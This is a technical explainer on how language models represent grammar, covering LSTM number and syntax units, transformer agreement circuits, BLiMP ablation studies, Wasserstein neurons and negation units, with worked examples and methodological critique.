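f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first three lines are the forget, input and output gates, and the fifth is the update rule already given for the quotation cell. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ to between −1 and 1. The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the constants $b$ are the learned weights. The symbol $\odot$ means unit-by-unit multiplication.

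This example follows the plural unit through "the boys near the car greet". The values below are invented, but they follow the solution that Lakretz and colleagues describe. The singular and plural units each represent their grammatical number with a negative value.

| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | New material | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
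| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

At "boys", the forget gate clears the old value and the input gate lets in the new one. The forget gate then preserves that value while the input gate closes, blocking the input from "car", which would push the cell the other way. If both gates had been at 0.5 at "car", the new cell value would have been $0.5 \times (-0.9) + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0$, and the subject's number would have been lost.

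The network predicts the verb immediately after reading "car", so the output gate has to be open at that point. The unit then outputs $\tanh(-0.9) \approx -0.72$. Suppose its weights are −2 to "greet" and +2 to "greets". The unit raises the score of "greet" by 1.43 and lowers that of "greets" by the same amount, which makes "greet" about 17.5 times as probable as "greets" if everything else is equal.

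The actual gate and cell values followed this scheme closely. The weights from each number unit to the verbs also formed separate groups for singular and plural forms, while those from two arbitrary units did not. The only departure from the scheme was that the input gate stayed partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest this may help with compounds such as "car doors", where the second noun determines the number.

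The plural unit's input gate opens only for plural subjects, so its cell stays close to zero after a singular subject. Setting the unit to zero in a sentence with a plural subject therefore gives it roughly the value it would have after a singular one.

The network also has a source of "singular" besides unit 988. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split the same network's activations into the part that came from a chosen phrase and the part that came from elsewhere, including the constants $b$. When they kept only the contribution of the constants in the gates, the network chose the singular verb almost every time. It was right on 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" and on none like "the boys near the car greet". Singular is therefore a default built into the weights, and a plural verb requires evidence from the subject. The default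 doesn't simply copy word frequencies, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text. But it is too weak to reliably keep the verb singular when a singular subject is followed by a plural attractor, since accuracy fell to 54.2% without unit 988.

### Short-range units

The network still handled simple sentences, and those with only one or two adverbs before the verb, after the loss of any single unit. To find out what else carried number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the network's activity at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988. They then applied it at later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for consistently reversed answers.

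The classifier worked well for a few words, but its AUC fell to zero at the second noun because the rest of the network now represented the number of "car" instead of "boys". Classifiers that used only one of the two long-range units stayed accurate throughout.

The researchers identified ten of these short-range number units. Each one reliably encoded the number of the most recent noun. Silencing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than silencing random sets of ten did. Number is therefore stored in at least two ways, and the claim about units 776 and 988 applies only when the subject is some distance from its verb. When the network chose the wrong verb form, the long-range units almost always still encoded the right number, so the short-range units may have overridden them. Lakretz and colleagues left this question to later work.

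### Unit 1150 and the gates

Units 776 and 988 can preserve a number only if their gates open and close at the right words, which depends on the sentence's structure. To find units that might track structure, the researchers labelled each word with its syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth climbs from 1 at "ten" to 6 at "teachers" and falls back to 2 at "are". Depth tends to increase with a word's position in the sentence, so they sampled words in a way that separated the two. A regression trained to predict depth from the activity of all the units explained about 85% of the variation in new examples.

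A small group of units had unusually large weights in the regression. Silencing the group lowered accuracy on sentences with an attractor more than silencing random groups of the same size did, although the difference for "the boys near the car greet" was not quite significant ($p = 0.052$). One member, unit 1150, was easy to interpret because its cell value rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between.

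Unit 1150 also had exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units. The table gives each connection's z-score, which is how many standard deviations it is from the average connection into that gate.

| Connection from unit 1150 to | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 776 (plural) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| Unit 988 (singular) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

The signs match what the storage scheme requires. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored values. Suppose it adds 4 to the sum inside a forget gate and subtracts 4 from the sum inside an input gate, and the other terms in each sum cancel out. The gates are then at $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$ and $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.02$, and about 95% of the stored value remains after three words. After the verb, unit 1150 turns negative and both effects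 reverse, so the number units can store the number of a new subject.

The evidence for unit 1150's role is weaker than the evidence for the number units. The researchers silenced each of the 1,300 units individually, including 1150, but only silencing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance. Something else presumably helps control the gates when unit 1150 is silenced. The researchers also inferred the unit's role from its connection weights, without removing those connections to test whether the number units failed. The other syntax units had no easily interpretable behaviour and no clear influence on the number units.

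### Italian, gender and 20 networks

The 2019 study mentions only briefly that its main findings held for networks with other random starting weights. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this systematically on Italian networks in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They used the one that Gulordava and colleagues had released and trained 19 more that differed only in their starting weights.

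The mechanism appeared again in a slightly different form. Unit 815, the most important in the released network, represents both singular and plural, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. Silencing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% when the subject was plural and the attractor singular, and from 98% to 95% in the reverse case. No single ablation reduced accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks, so the most dramatic part of the English result did not replicate.

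The researchers then silenced units together, starting with those whose individual removal had reduced accuracy most. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were silenced, and every network reached chance by the third. With more units silenced, average accuracy fell to about 10%. A network that had only lost the subject's number would have scored around 50%, so these networks were systematically predicting the singular. Accuracy fell significantly less for singular subjects with a plural attractor, which suggests a singular default like the one in English. In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit had the expected pattern of gates and cell values. In seven of these, one unit handled both numbers, as unit 815 does.

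Italian adjectives also agree with the subject in gender. In "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is good-looking"), "bello" has to be masculine despite the feminine noun in between. A few units again carried the gender information. Silencing the top three units in each network lowered average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones, with no sign of a default gender. The study did not look for an Italian counterpart to unit 1150, so the evidence for a syntax unit that controls the gates comes only from English.

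### Two subjects at once

A mechanism with so few units should have trouble holding two numbers at once. Consider the English version of one of the Italian test sentences:

> The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids …

"Son" agrees with "avoids", and "girl" agrees with "loves". Other nouns separate both subjects from their verbs, and the network has to store the number of both subjects at the same time. Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the long-range units would store the number of "son" and be unable to store the number of "girl" as well. The network should therefore get the outer verb right and the inner verb wrong, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject.

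As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the outer subject, but stayed above chance on the outer verb. General difficulty with complicated sentences would not explain why the network handled the longer dependency better than the shorter one. Two comparisons also support this explanation. Without "next to the fathers", the inner subject stands directly before its verb, where short-range units can help, and the network did better than chance on that verb. The network made almost no errors when the two dependencies followed one another, as in "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows", because the first dependency was complete before the long-range unit had to store the second subject's number.

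The researchers also asked 61 Italian-speaking psychology students to read sentences one word at a time and report any errors. Like the network, the students missed more agreement errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, especially when the subjects differed in number. Unlike the network, they did not do significantly worse when the inner subject was further from its verb, and they stayed just above chance on the hardest sentences ($p = 0.028$). People may therefore have a similar bottleneck with more capacity, but similar errors are weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

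Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, questions whether the comparison was fair. The students had 40 practice sentences at the start of each session and feedback after every answer, while the networks had neither. When Lampinen reanalysed the students' answers, they seemed to perform near chance when they first saw the hardest sentences. Lampinen also gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer, two grammatical example sentences before each question, and it made fewer errors than the students in every condition. These results undermine the conclusion that people have an ability that language models lack, but they don't affect the explanation of why the LSTM failed, which is based on the network's units.

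A single LSTM unit can store the grammatical number of more than one noun at a time. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on an artificial language full of nested sentences. In one LSTM, unit 23 carried the numbers of three nouns at once by storing them at different scales. For example, if the latest noun contributes ±0.6 to a unit's value, the one before it ±0.2 and the first ±0.1, each of the eight possible combinations of singular and plural gives a different total. Silencing unit 23 reduced accuracy on several outer verbs to chance when their subjects were singular. This storage scheme broke down when more words separated the nouns, and none of the networks learned a rule that worked for deeper nesting than they had seen in training.

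### The strength of the claim, and transformers

Few claims about single units have this much support. Units 776 and 988 have large and opposite effects, the equations and weights explain how the units could produce them, and the explanation correctly predicted a failure on sentences not used to find the units. The evidence is weakest on selectivity. The researchers studied the units mostly on template sentences about boys and cars, and did not measure how often they respond to something other than a subject's number in ordinary text. They also did not set a number unit to its "plural" value in a singular sentence to see whether the verb would change. The network also has short-range number units, so the two long-range units are not the only ones that hold grammatical number.

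The result may not extend to transformers, because it depends on how an LSTM stores information. An LSTM has to carry the subject's number through every word up to the verb. Lakretz and colleagues suspect, as Radford and colleagues did, that gating each unit separately makes a network more likely to store a simple feature in a single unit. They note that networks with other kinds of unit might develop a different mechanism. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that transformers have no built-in recurrence. An attention layer can retrieve information directly from the subject's position when the transformer predicts the verb, so no unit has to hold the number through the words in between.

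*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 models, given no example sentences, also fell below chance on the inner verb when its singular subject stood among plural nouns. Unlike the LSTM work, the paper did not explain this failure in terms of individual units. Similar errors alone would not show that a transformer uses the same mechanism as the LSTM.

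## Syntax units in transformers

After "the boys near the car", a transformer can use attention to retrieve the subject's number directly from "boys". At the last position, an attention head gives each token $j$ so far a weight $\alpha_j$. The weights sum to 1, and the head adds

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\, M\mathbf{x}_j$$

to the residual stream, where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the token's normalised residual vector and $M$ is a learned matrix. Suppose $M\mathbf{x}_j$ has a value of +1 along some direction for plural nouns, −1 for singular nouns and 0 for other words. If the head gives "boys" a weight of 0.8 and "car" a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.7 along that direction, which favours a plural verb. Nothing has to play the part of the LSTM's gates, but MLP neurons may still be needed at both ends, to detect the subject's number and to turn the signal into a verb form.

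Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced these steps in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". Their circuit consists of one attention head and 18 MLP neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and are highly active on plural nouns, but no more active on singular nouns than on words that aren't nouns. The head, in the third-last layer, moves the subject's grammatical number to the prompt's final position. There, eight neurons in the last two layers adjust the verb prediction, some pushing towards the correct form and others against it.

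Before any intervention, the correct verb form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. When Yao and colleagues replaced the whole circuit's activations with their averages, this fell to about twice as probable. When they instead copied in the circuit's activations from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural, the wrong form became about ten times as probable as the correct one. On a logarithmic scale, averaging removed 78% of the gap between the two forms, and copying had 83% of the effect of changing the noun itself. The circuit worked nearly as well on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed on templates with an added adverb.

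Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim the circuit is complete. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number. Most of the main head's effect passes through one direction in its 256-dimensional output, so the closest counterpart to the LSTM's plural unit may be a direction in an attention head rather than a neuron. Another study, covered below with learned features, found a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons for subject-verb agreement.

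### Earlier studies of agreement neurons

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured how much of a model's preference passes through each unit. They gave the model a prompt such as "The mother behind the cars" and set one unit to the value it would have had if the subject had been "mothers". If $y$ is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and $y'$ is the same ratio after the change, the unit's indirect effect is the average of

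$$\frac{y'}{y} - 1.$$

A unit that raises the ratio from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore has an effect of 1.

In GPT-2, the effects grew steadily towards the top layers when the verb came straight after the subject. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest and upper-middle layers and disappeared at the top. This difference resembles the LSTM's division between short-range and long-range units, although it could also reflect one mechanism whose output the model uses differently.

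*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) extended the method to five languages. In English, different sentence structures shared many of their 30 most influential units. Almost none of these units were among the most influential for common word pairs or plausible noun-adjective combinations. Different languages shared far fewer units than different structures did. In the multilingual model XGLM, long-distance agreement was spread over most of the units.

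Both studies call their units neurons, but the units are coordinates of vectors as wide as the residual stream. BERT's 9,984 units, for example, are 768 coordinates at each of 13 levels. The largest recent study also calls such coordinates neurons.

### Units for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied more than subject-verb agreement. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 phenomena in English grammar. Each pair contains a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL and one each from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

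For each phenomenon, the researchers recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token of each sentence. They then computed a t-statistic for each unit, the difference between its average absolute activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences divided by its standard error. They kept the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics.

This method finds units that react to an error, which are not necessarily the units that store grammatical number. A unit that stored only the number of "boys" would have the same value in "The boys greet the teacher" and "The boys greets the teacher", so its t-statistic would be zero. The method could therefore miss units like 776 and 988 in the LSTM when the sentence pairs differ only in the verb.

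The selected units were consistent. When the researchers split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and searched each half separately, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with 1% for random sets. As a control, they used only grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, and the overlap fell to 1.03%.

To test whether the models use these units, the researchers identified the units on half of the pairs, set them to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, while the other five models lost an average of 3.9. DeepSeek, one of those five, lost 0.8, with inconsistent effects across phenomena. Phenomena with more consistent units did not lose more accuracy after ablation.

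### Which phenomena share units

BLiMP sorts its phenomena into 12 categories based on linguistic theory. For eight of them, the table gives the average percentage of units that two phenomena share. Anaphor agreement concerns words such as "herself", which must match the noun they refer to. Filler-gap dependencies link a word such as "what" to a gap later in the sentence, as in "what did she buy".

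| Category | Shared within the category | Shared with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 68.9 | 10.1 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Anaphor agreement | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Ellipsis | 13.6 | 4.5 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 13.2 | 5.2 |
| Argument structure | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Irregular forms | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Quantifiers | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The three kinds of agreement overlap with each other by 15% to 23%, but with phenomena that don't involve agreement by only 6% to 8%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a category of its own in the models. They found no general "syntax unit", since even the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was among the top 1% for only 52 of the 67 phenomena.

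Part of the overlap within categories comes from the benchmark. The two phenomena that share the most units (86%) both test whether a determiner and a noun agree in number, one by changing the noun and the other by changing the determiner.

A further control raises more doubt about the category. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that reacted to these changes had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. The researchers point out that this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement. However, it is close to the 15% at the bottom of that range, and well above the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and the rest of syntax. Some of the shared units may therefore react to any unexpected word.

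Better evidence of specialisation for syntax comes from larger components. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares grammars whose rules depend on how words group into phrases with grammars whose rules depend on word order alone. It reports causal evidence that models process the two with largely separate components, and that the components for phrase structure do not depend on meaning.

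Constructions with few units in common may still share a mechanism. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka copied activations of attention heads and whole MLP blocks between sentences. They found that different filler-gap constructions share a highly localised mechanism, although these constructions share only 13% of their units in the table above.

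Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared languages, using Gemma. English agreement phenomena shared 10% of their units with Russian ones and 2% with Chinese ones. Among 90 languages, the overlap for subject-verb agreement ranged from zero, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Languages with more similar syntax tended to share more units. Similar languages often share vocabulary as well, so syntax may not be the only reason for the overlap.

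### Would any other axes have done as well?

These units are coordinates of the residual stream, whose basis is at most weakly privileged. Both main findings, consistency and the effect of ablation, could arise even if the axes meant nothing.

Suppose a model marks an ungrammatical sentence by adding a vector $\mathbf{d}$ to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{d}$ points in an arbitrary direction. Every coordinate then changes by its own component of $\mathbf{d}$. If the coordinates are equally noisy, those with the largest components will have the highest t-statistics in both halves of the data, so the selection will look consistent. These coordinates also contain more than their share of $\mathbf{d}$. The components of a random direction in many dimensions roughly follow a bell curve, so the largest 1% of them account for a share of the squared length equal to

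$$\int_{|z|>2.58} z^2\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz \approx 0.08.$$

Zeroing the selected 1% would therefore remove about eight times as much of the squared length as zeroing a random 1%. To test directly whether the models' own axes are special, one could rotate the residual stream at random and repeat the procedure, as de Varda and colleagues did for other linguistic properties. If the rotated axes were just as consistent and just as damaging to remove, the original axes would not be special. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the original axes.

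The sets are also large. One per cent of GPT-2 XL is 768 units (1,600 coordinates in each of 48 layers), and one per cent of Mistral is 1,310. These totals include some repeats. Each layer adds to the residual stream and passes it on, so a coordinate that matters in one layer will often matter in the next, where it is counted as another unit.

The advantage over random units depends heavily on how many units the researchers ablate and how.

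| Ablation | Points lost, selected units | Points lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing 0.5% of units | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Zeroing 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Zeroing 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Setting 1% to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |

At 5%, ablating random units did almost as much damage as ablating the selected ones, presumably because losing so many units harms the model in general. The mean ablation in the last row sets every selected unit to the same number, the average over all units in all layers, instead of the usual choice of each unit's own average. This number is close to zero in most of the models, so the test adds little to zero ablation there. The test can't distinguish a unit that signals errors from one whose constant value later layers depend on.

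The comparison with random units also doesn't show that the damage is specific, since ablating the units for subject-verb agreement might harm ellipsis or ordinary prediction just as much. A more detailed search suggested that agreement depends mostly on MLP layers, while filler-gap dependencies depend more on attention. But the units in that search were coordinates of each layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its MLP neurons.

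### Wasserstein neurons

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studied actual MLP neurons and used a stricter control. It focused on a neuron's pre-activation, the number that goes into the nonlinearity. In gated models, this is the gate-side value, $\mathbf{w}^{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$. For most neurons, the pre-activations over a large text roughly follow a bell curve. A Wasserstein neuron is one whose pre-activations depart unusually far from that curve.

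The researchers measure this departure by rescaling a neuron's pre-activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computing the Wasserstein distance to the standard bell curve. That distance is the average amount the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the main experiments, they select the 1% of neurons with the greatest distance in each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is 143 neurons per layer, or about 4,600 in total.

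Such neurons tend to produce very different outputs for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measure this on random pairs of tokens. For each pair, they divide the distance between the neuron's two outputs by the distance between the two input vectors, after normalising both. The average ratio is the neuron's "mapping difficulty". Ranking Llama's neurons by mapping difficulty instead gives largely the same top 1%, and the ablations give similar results.

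In Pythia 1.4B, neuron 5176 of the second MLP layer strongly separates the preposition "for" from the determiner "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separated most, both values were negative rather than opposite in sign, with one much more negative than the other.

This distinction is preserved because Pythia's nonlinearity is GELU, which multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. GELU turns a pre-activation of −0.5 into −0.154, so the neuron subtracts a little of its output vector from the residual stream. A pre-activation of −3 becomes −0.004, which has almost no effect. ReLU would turn both pre-activations into zero.

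The top-activating examples would not show this, because they come from the positive end of the range. The lowest activations would not show it either, because GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 at a pre-activation of about −0.75, then rises back towards zero as the pre-activation becomes more negative. The Swish function in gated models has the same shape. A list of the lowest activations would therefore contain moderately negative cases, while the most negative ones would look like tokens on which the neuron is inactive. Finding the distinction requires looking at the pre-activations.

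### Damage to grammar and to other abilities

Kong and colleagues tested three models by setting only the negative pre-activations of the Wasserstein neurons to zero. To control for general damage, they did the same to the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding neurons until the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose about as much as it had in the first test. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

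They measured grammar with BLiMP and with TSE, a set of about 350,000 minimal pairs that test subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "ever", which usually need a negation. Eight other benchmarks covered science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a simple average for the eight benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Intact | Wasserstein neurons ablated | Matched neurons ablated |
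|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| | Eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| | Eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| | Eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

In Llama and Mistral, ablating the Wasserstein neurons mainly harmed grammar, while ablating the matched neurons mainly harmed other abilities. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The second result rules out the possibility, left open by the first, that grammar is simply more fragile than other abilities.

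The pattern is different in Qwen, where intervening on the Wasserstein neurons hurt grammar more than intervening on the matched neurons did, but also hurt the other benchmarks slightly more on average. The researchers acknowledge that the results vary by model.

The size of the effect on grammar depends on the test. Llama's and Mistral's accuracy on TSE fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy on BLiMP fell by only four to five points. BLiMP covers a much wider range of grammar, including agreement and words such as "ever". The damage therefore seems severe for some constructions but not for grammar as a whole. In Llama, ablating just the first four layers raised the error on TSE's "ever" sentences by about 20 points.

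It is also uncertain whether "syntax" is the right name for what these neurons detect. Ablating the Wasserstein neurons damaged predictions of determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles more than the matched ablation did, but not predictions of nouns, main verbs or adjectives. Other neurons in the same layer as 5176 separate "and" from other words, or pick out punctuation or numerals. These are distinctions between kinds of word, which a model needs in order to apply a rule such as agreement, but they aren't the rule itself. The ablation is evidence that grammar depends heavily on this set of neurons, but weaker evidence that they do anything specifically grammatical.

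The positive range of these neurons matters too. Zeroing their positive pre-activations raised perplexity more than zeroing the negative ones. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2% raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, so the sign matters, but a model with perplexity that high has lost far more than its grammar. In Llama, unlike in Pythia, the pairs that these neurons separated most did usually have opposite signs.

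### Specialisation during training

In Pythia, the Wasserstein distances of the neurons that end up highest on this measure rise sharply within the first 25,000 training steps, or about 50 billion tokens, and track the model's accuracy on TSE. Many things improve together during training, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. Kong and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation at successive checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Ablating these neurons harmed the model's grammar more as their distributions became less bell-shaped, while the harm from ablating random or matched neurons showed little or no such trend.

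Duan and colleagues (2025) used a syntactic selectivity index to track how selective units emerge during training. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the index as measuring how strongly a unit distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon, relative to other phenomena. Ablating high-scoring units raised perplexity on grammatical sentences. The index improves on a search for one phenomenon at a time, because a unit that reacts equally to every kind of error scores low. However, it compares a unit's responses only across grammatical phenomena, so a unit could score highly for agreement and also respond to legal documents. Higher perplexity also doesn't show that the damage is confined to grammar, which is why Kong and colleagues matched perplexity.

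The units responsible for a behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays stable. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia models learned agreement within about 2,000 of their 143,000 training steps and stayed accurate afterwards. But the number of subject neurons needed to account for at least half of the effect generally fell, though not steadily. In the one-billion-parameter model it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Many of the same neurons remained important, but their signal began to pass through a different attention head. Neither this model nor any of ten training runs of a smaller one had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

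## Neurons and negation

To make sense of "The film was not long, but it was dull", a model has to notice the word "not", work out that it applies to "long" but not to "dull", and change its predictions accordingly. Different units could do these jobs, and researchers might call any of them a negation neuron:

- A word detector fires on "not" and perhaps on related words such as "never" and "no".
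- A scope marker is active on the words that the negation covers, such as "long" in this sentence.
- An answer-changing unit makes the model give a different answer because of the negation.

Researchers can identify a word detector from recorded activations alone, as they did for the neurons in OPT that respond to particular tokens. To identify a scope marker, they also need sentences in which "not" comes before a word it doesn't negate. In "The dog that barked is not brown", the negation covers "brown", while in "The dog that did not bark is brown", it covers only "bark". A unit that stays on after any "not" would be active on "brown" in both sentences, but a scope marker would be active on it only in the first. Researchers can identify an answer-changing unit only by changing its activation and checking whether the model's answer changes.

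### Reports of single negation units

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) make the most explicit claim about a single unit. They trained an LSTM to translate English into French and studied the part that processes the English sentence. They described unit 1960 as "learning negation" because of the ten words that activated it most: "no", "No", "not", "nothing", "nor", "neither", "or", "none", "whether" and "appeal".

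This is evidence that the unit detects negation words, though not very cleanly, since the last two words and "or" are not negations. A list of single words can't show whether the unit also follows the scope of a negation. The researchers ablated units, but in large groups. Zeroing the 50 units that recurred most reliably across training runs lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points, compared with 0.5 for the 50 least reliable. They did not report the effect of removing unit 1960 alone.

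In their study of universal neurons in GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues reported MLP neurons that activate selectively for negation. They labelled the text automatically with spaCy, a language-processing program, and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation $v$ each label explained:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

where $y$ is 1 for tokens with the label, $\beta$ is the share of such tokens, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. On ordinary text, this measure penalises false firings heavily. Take the earlier example of a neuron that fires on 95% of tokens with a feature and 1% of all others. If its activation is always 0 or 1, it scores 0.89 when half of the tokens have the feature, but only 0.08 when 1 in 1,000 do. The result is still only a correlation. Since spaCy attaches its negation labels to the negating word itself,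 it also supports a word detector rather than a scope marker.

The label "negation" can be misleading. One neuron in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* seems to have more to do with arithmetic signs than with the word "not". Part of its input weights matches the word "negative", and the paper describes that part as detecting negation or polarity. But the strongest positive activations shown come from code full of minus signs and a passage explaining that x − y equals x + (−y). The neuron also has strongly negative activations, which gated neurons allow, and these come from phrases about time, such as "until 1817" and "for many years".

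### Negation features and a misleading coordinate

Other reports concern features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of such features, lists one in Gemma-2B-IT that GPT-3.5 labeled "mentions of denial or negation". The feature is active on 0.223% of tokens. Its direction raises the scores of "not" and "necessarily" as the next token, so it may be predicting an upcoming "not" rather than doing any of the three jobs above. The catalogue entry includes no causal test.

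Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) ran causal tests on one feature in each of three models in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They looked for features that were more active at the verb in sentences like "We will not finish the chapter tonight" than in the same sentences without "not". They then added or subtracted a feature's direction at every token of a new sentence while the model translated it. An intervention counted as a success if the translation switched between negative and affirmative but otherwise kept its content. The table gives the range of success rates, in per cent, for sentences in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese.

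| Model | What activates the feature | Adding negation | Removing negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Negating words | 91–97 | 91–96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Words in negated contexts | 72–90 | 57–92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Both | 93–99 | 94–98 |

Gemma's feature behaves like a word detector, while Llama's is closer to a scope marker. However, each sentence had only one clause, so a feature that stayed on after any "not" would have looked much the same as a scope marker.

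The interventions show that one direction is enough to control negation in translation, but not that the model normally depends on that direction alone. The added vectors were two to six times as long as the average difference between negative and affirmative sentences, so they pushed the model well beyond its usual range. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because random vectors as long as that average difference typically added no negations and removed them in at most 8% of cases.

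Translation is also less demanding than question answering, because the model only has to carry the negation over into another language. This may be why a word detector could control the output so well. By contrast, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features selected by what activates them were relatively ineffective at changing what Gemma 2 models wrote, while features selected by their effect on the output worked much better.

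Nguyen and colleagues also found a residual coordinate in Gemma-3-4B that differs greatly between negative and affirmative sentences but has almost no effect on negation. For each language, they averaged the difference between the residual vectors of the two kinds of sentence. Coordinate 443 alone made up 86% to 93% of the squared length of this average difference. When they set that coordinate of the difference to zero and rescaled the rest to the original length, the success rate of interventions changed by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A search for the coordinate that changes most would therefore have wrongly identified it as a negation unit.

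### How often models ignore a negation

Language models have long handled negation poorly. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested BERT on pairs such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", taken from a 1983 study of people's electrical brain responses to words. Those responses suggested that people found "bird" the more expected ending in both cases, even though it makes the second sentence false.

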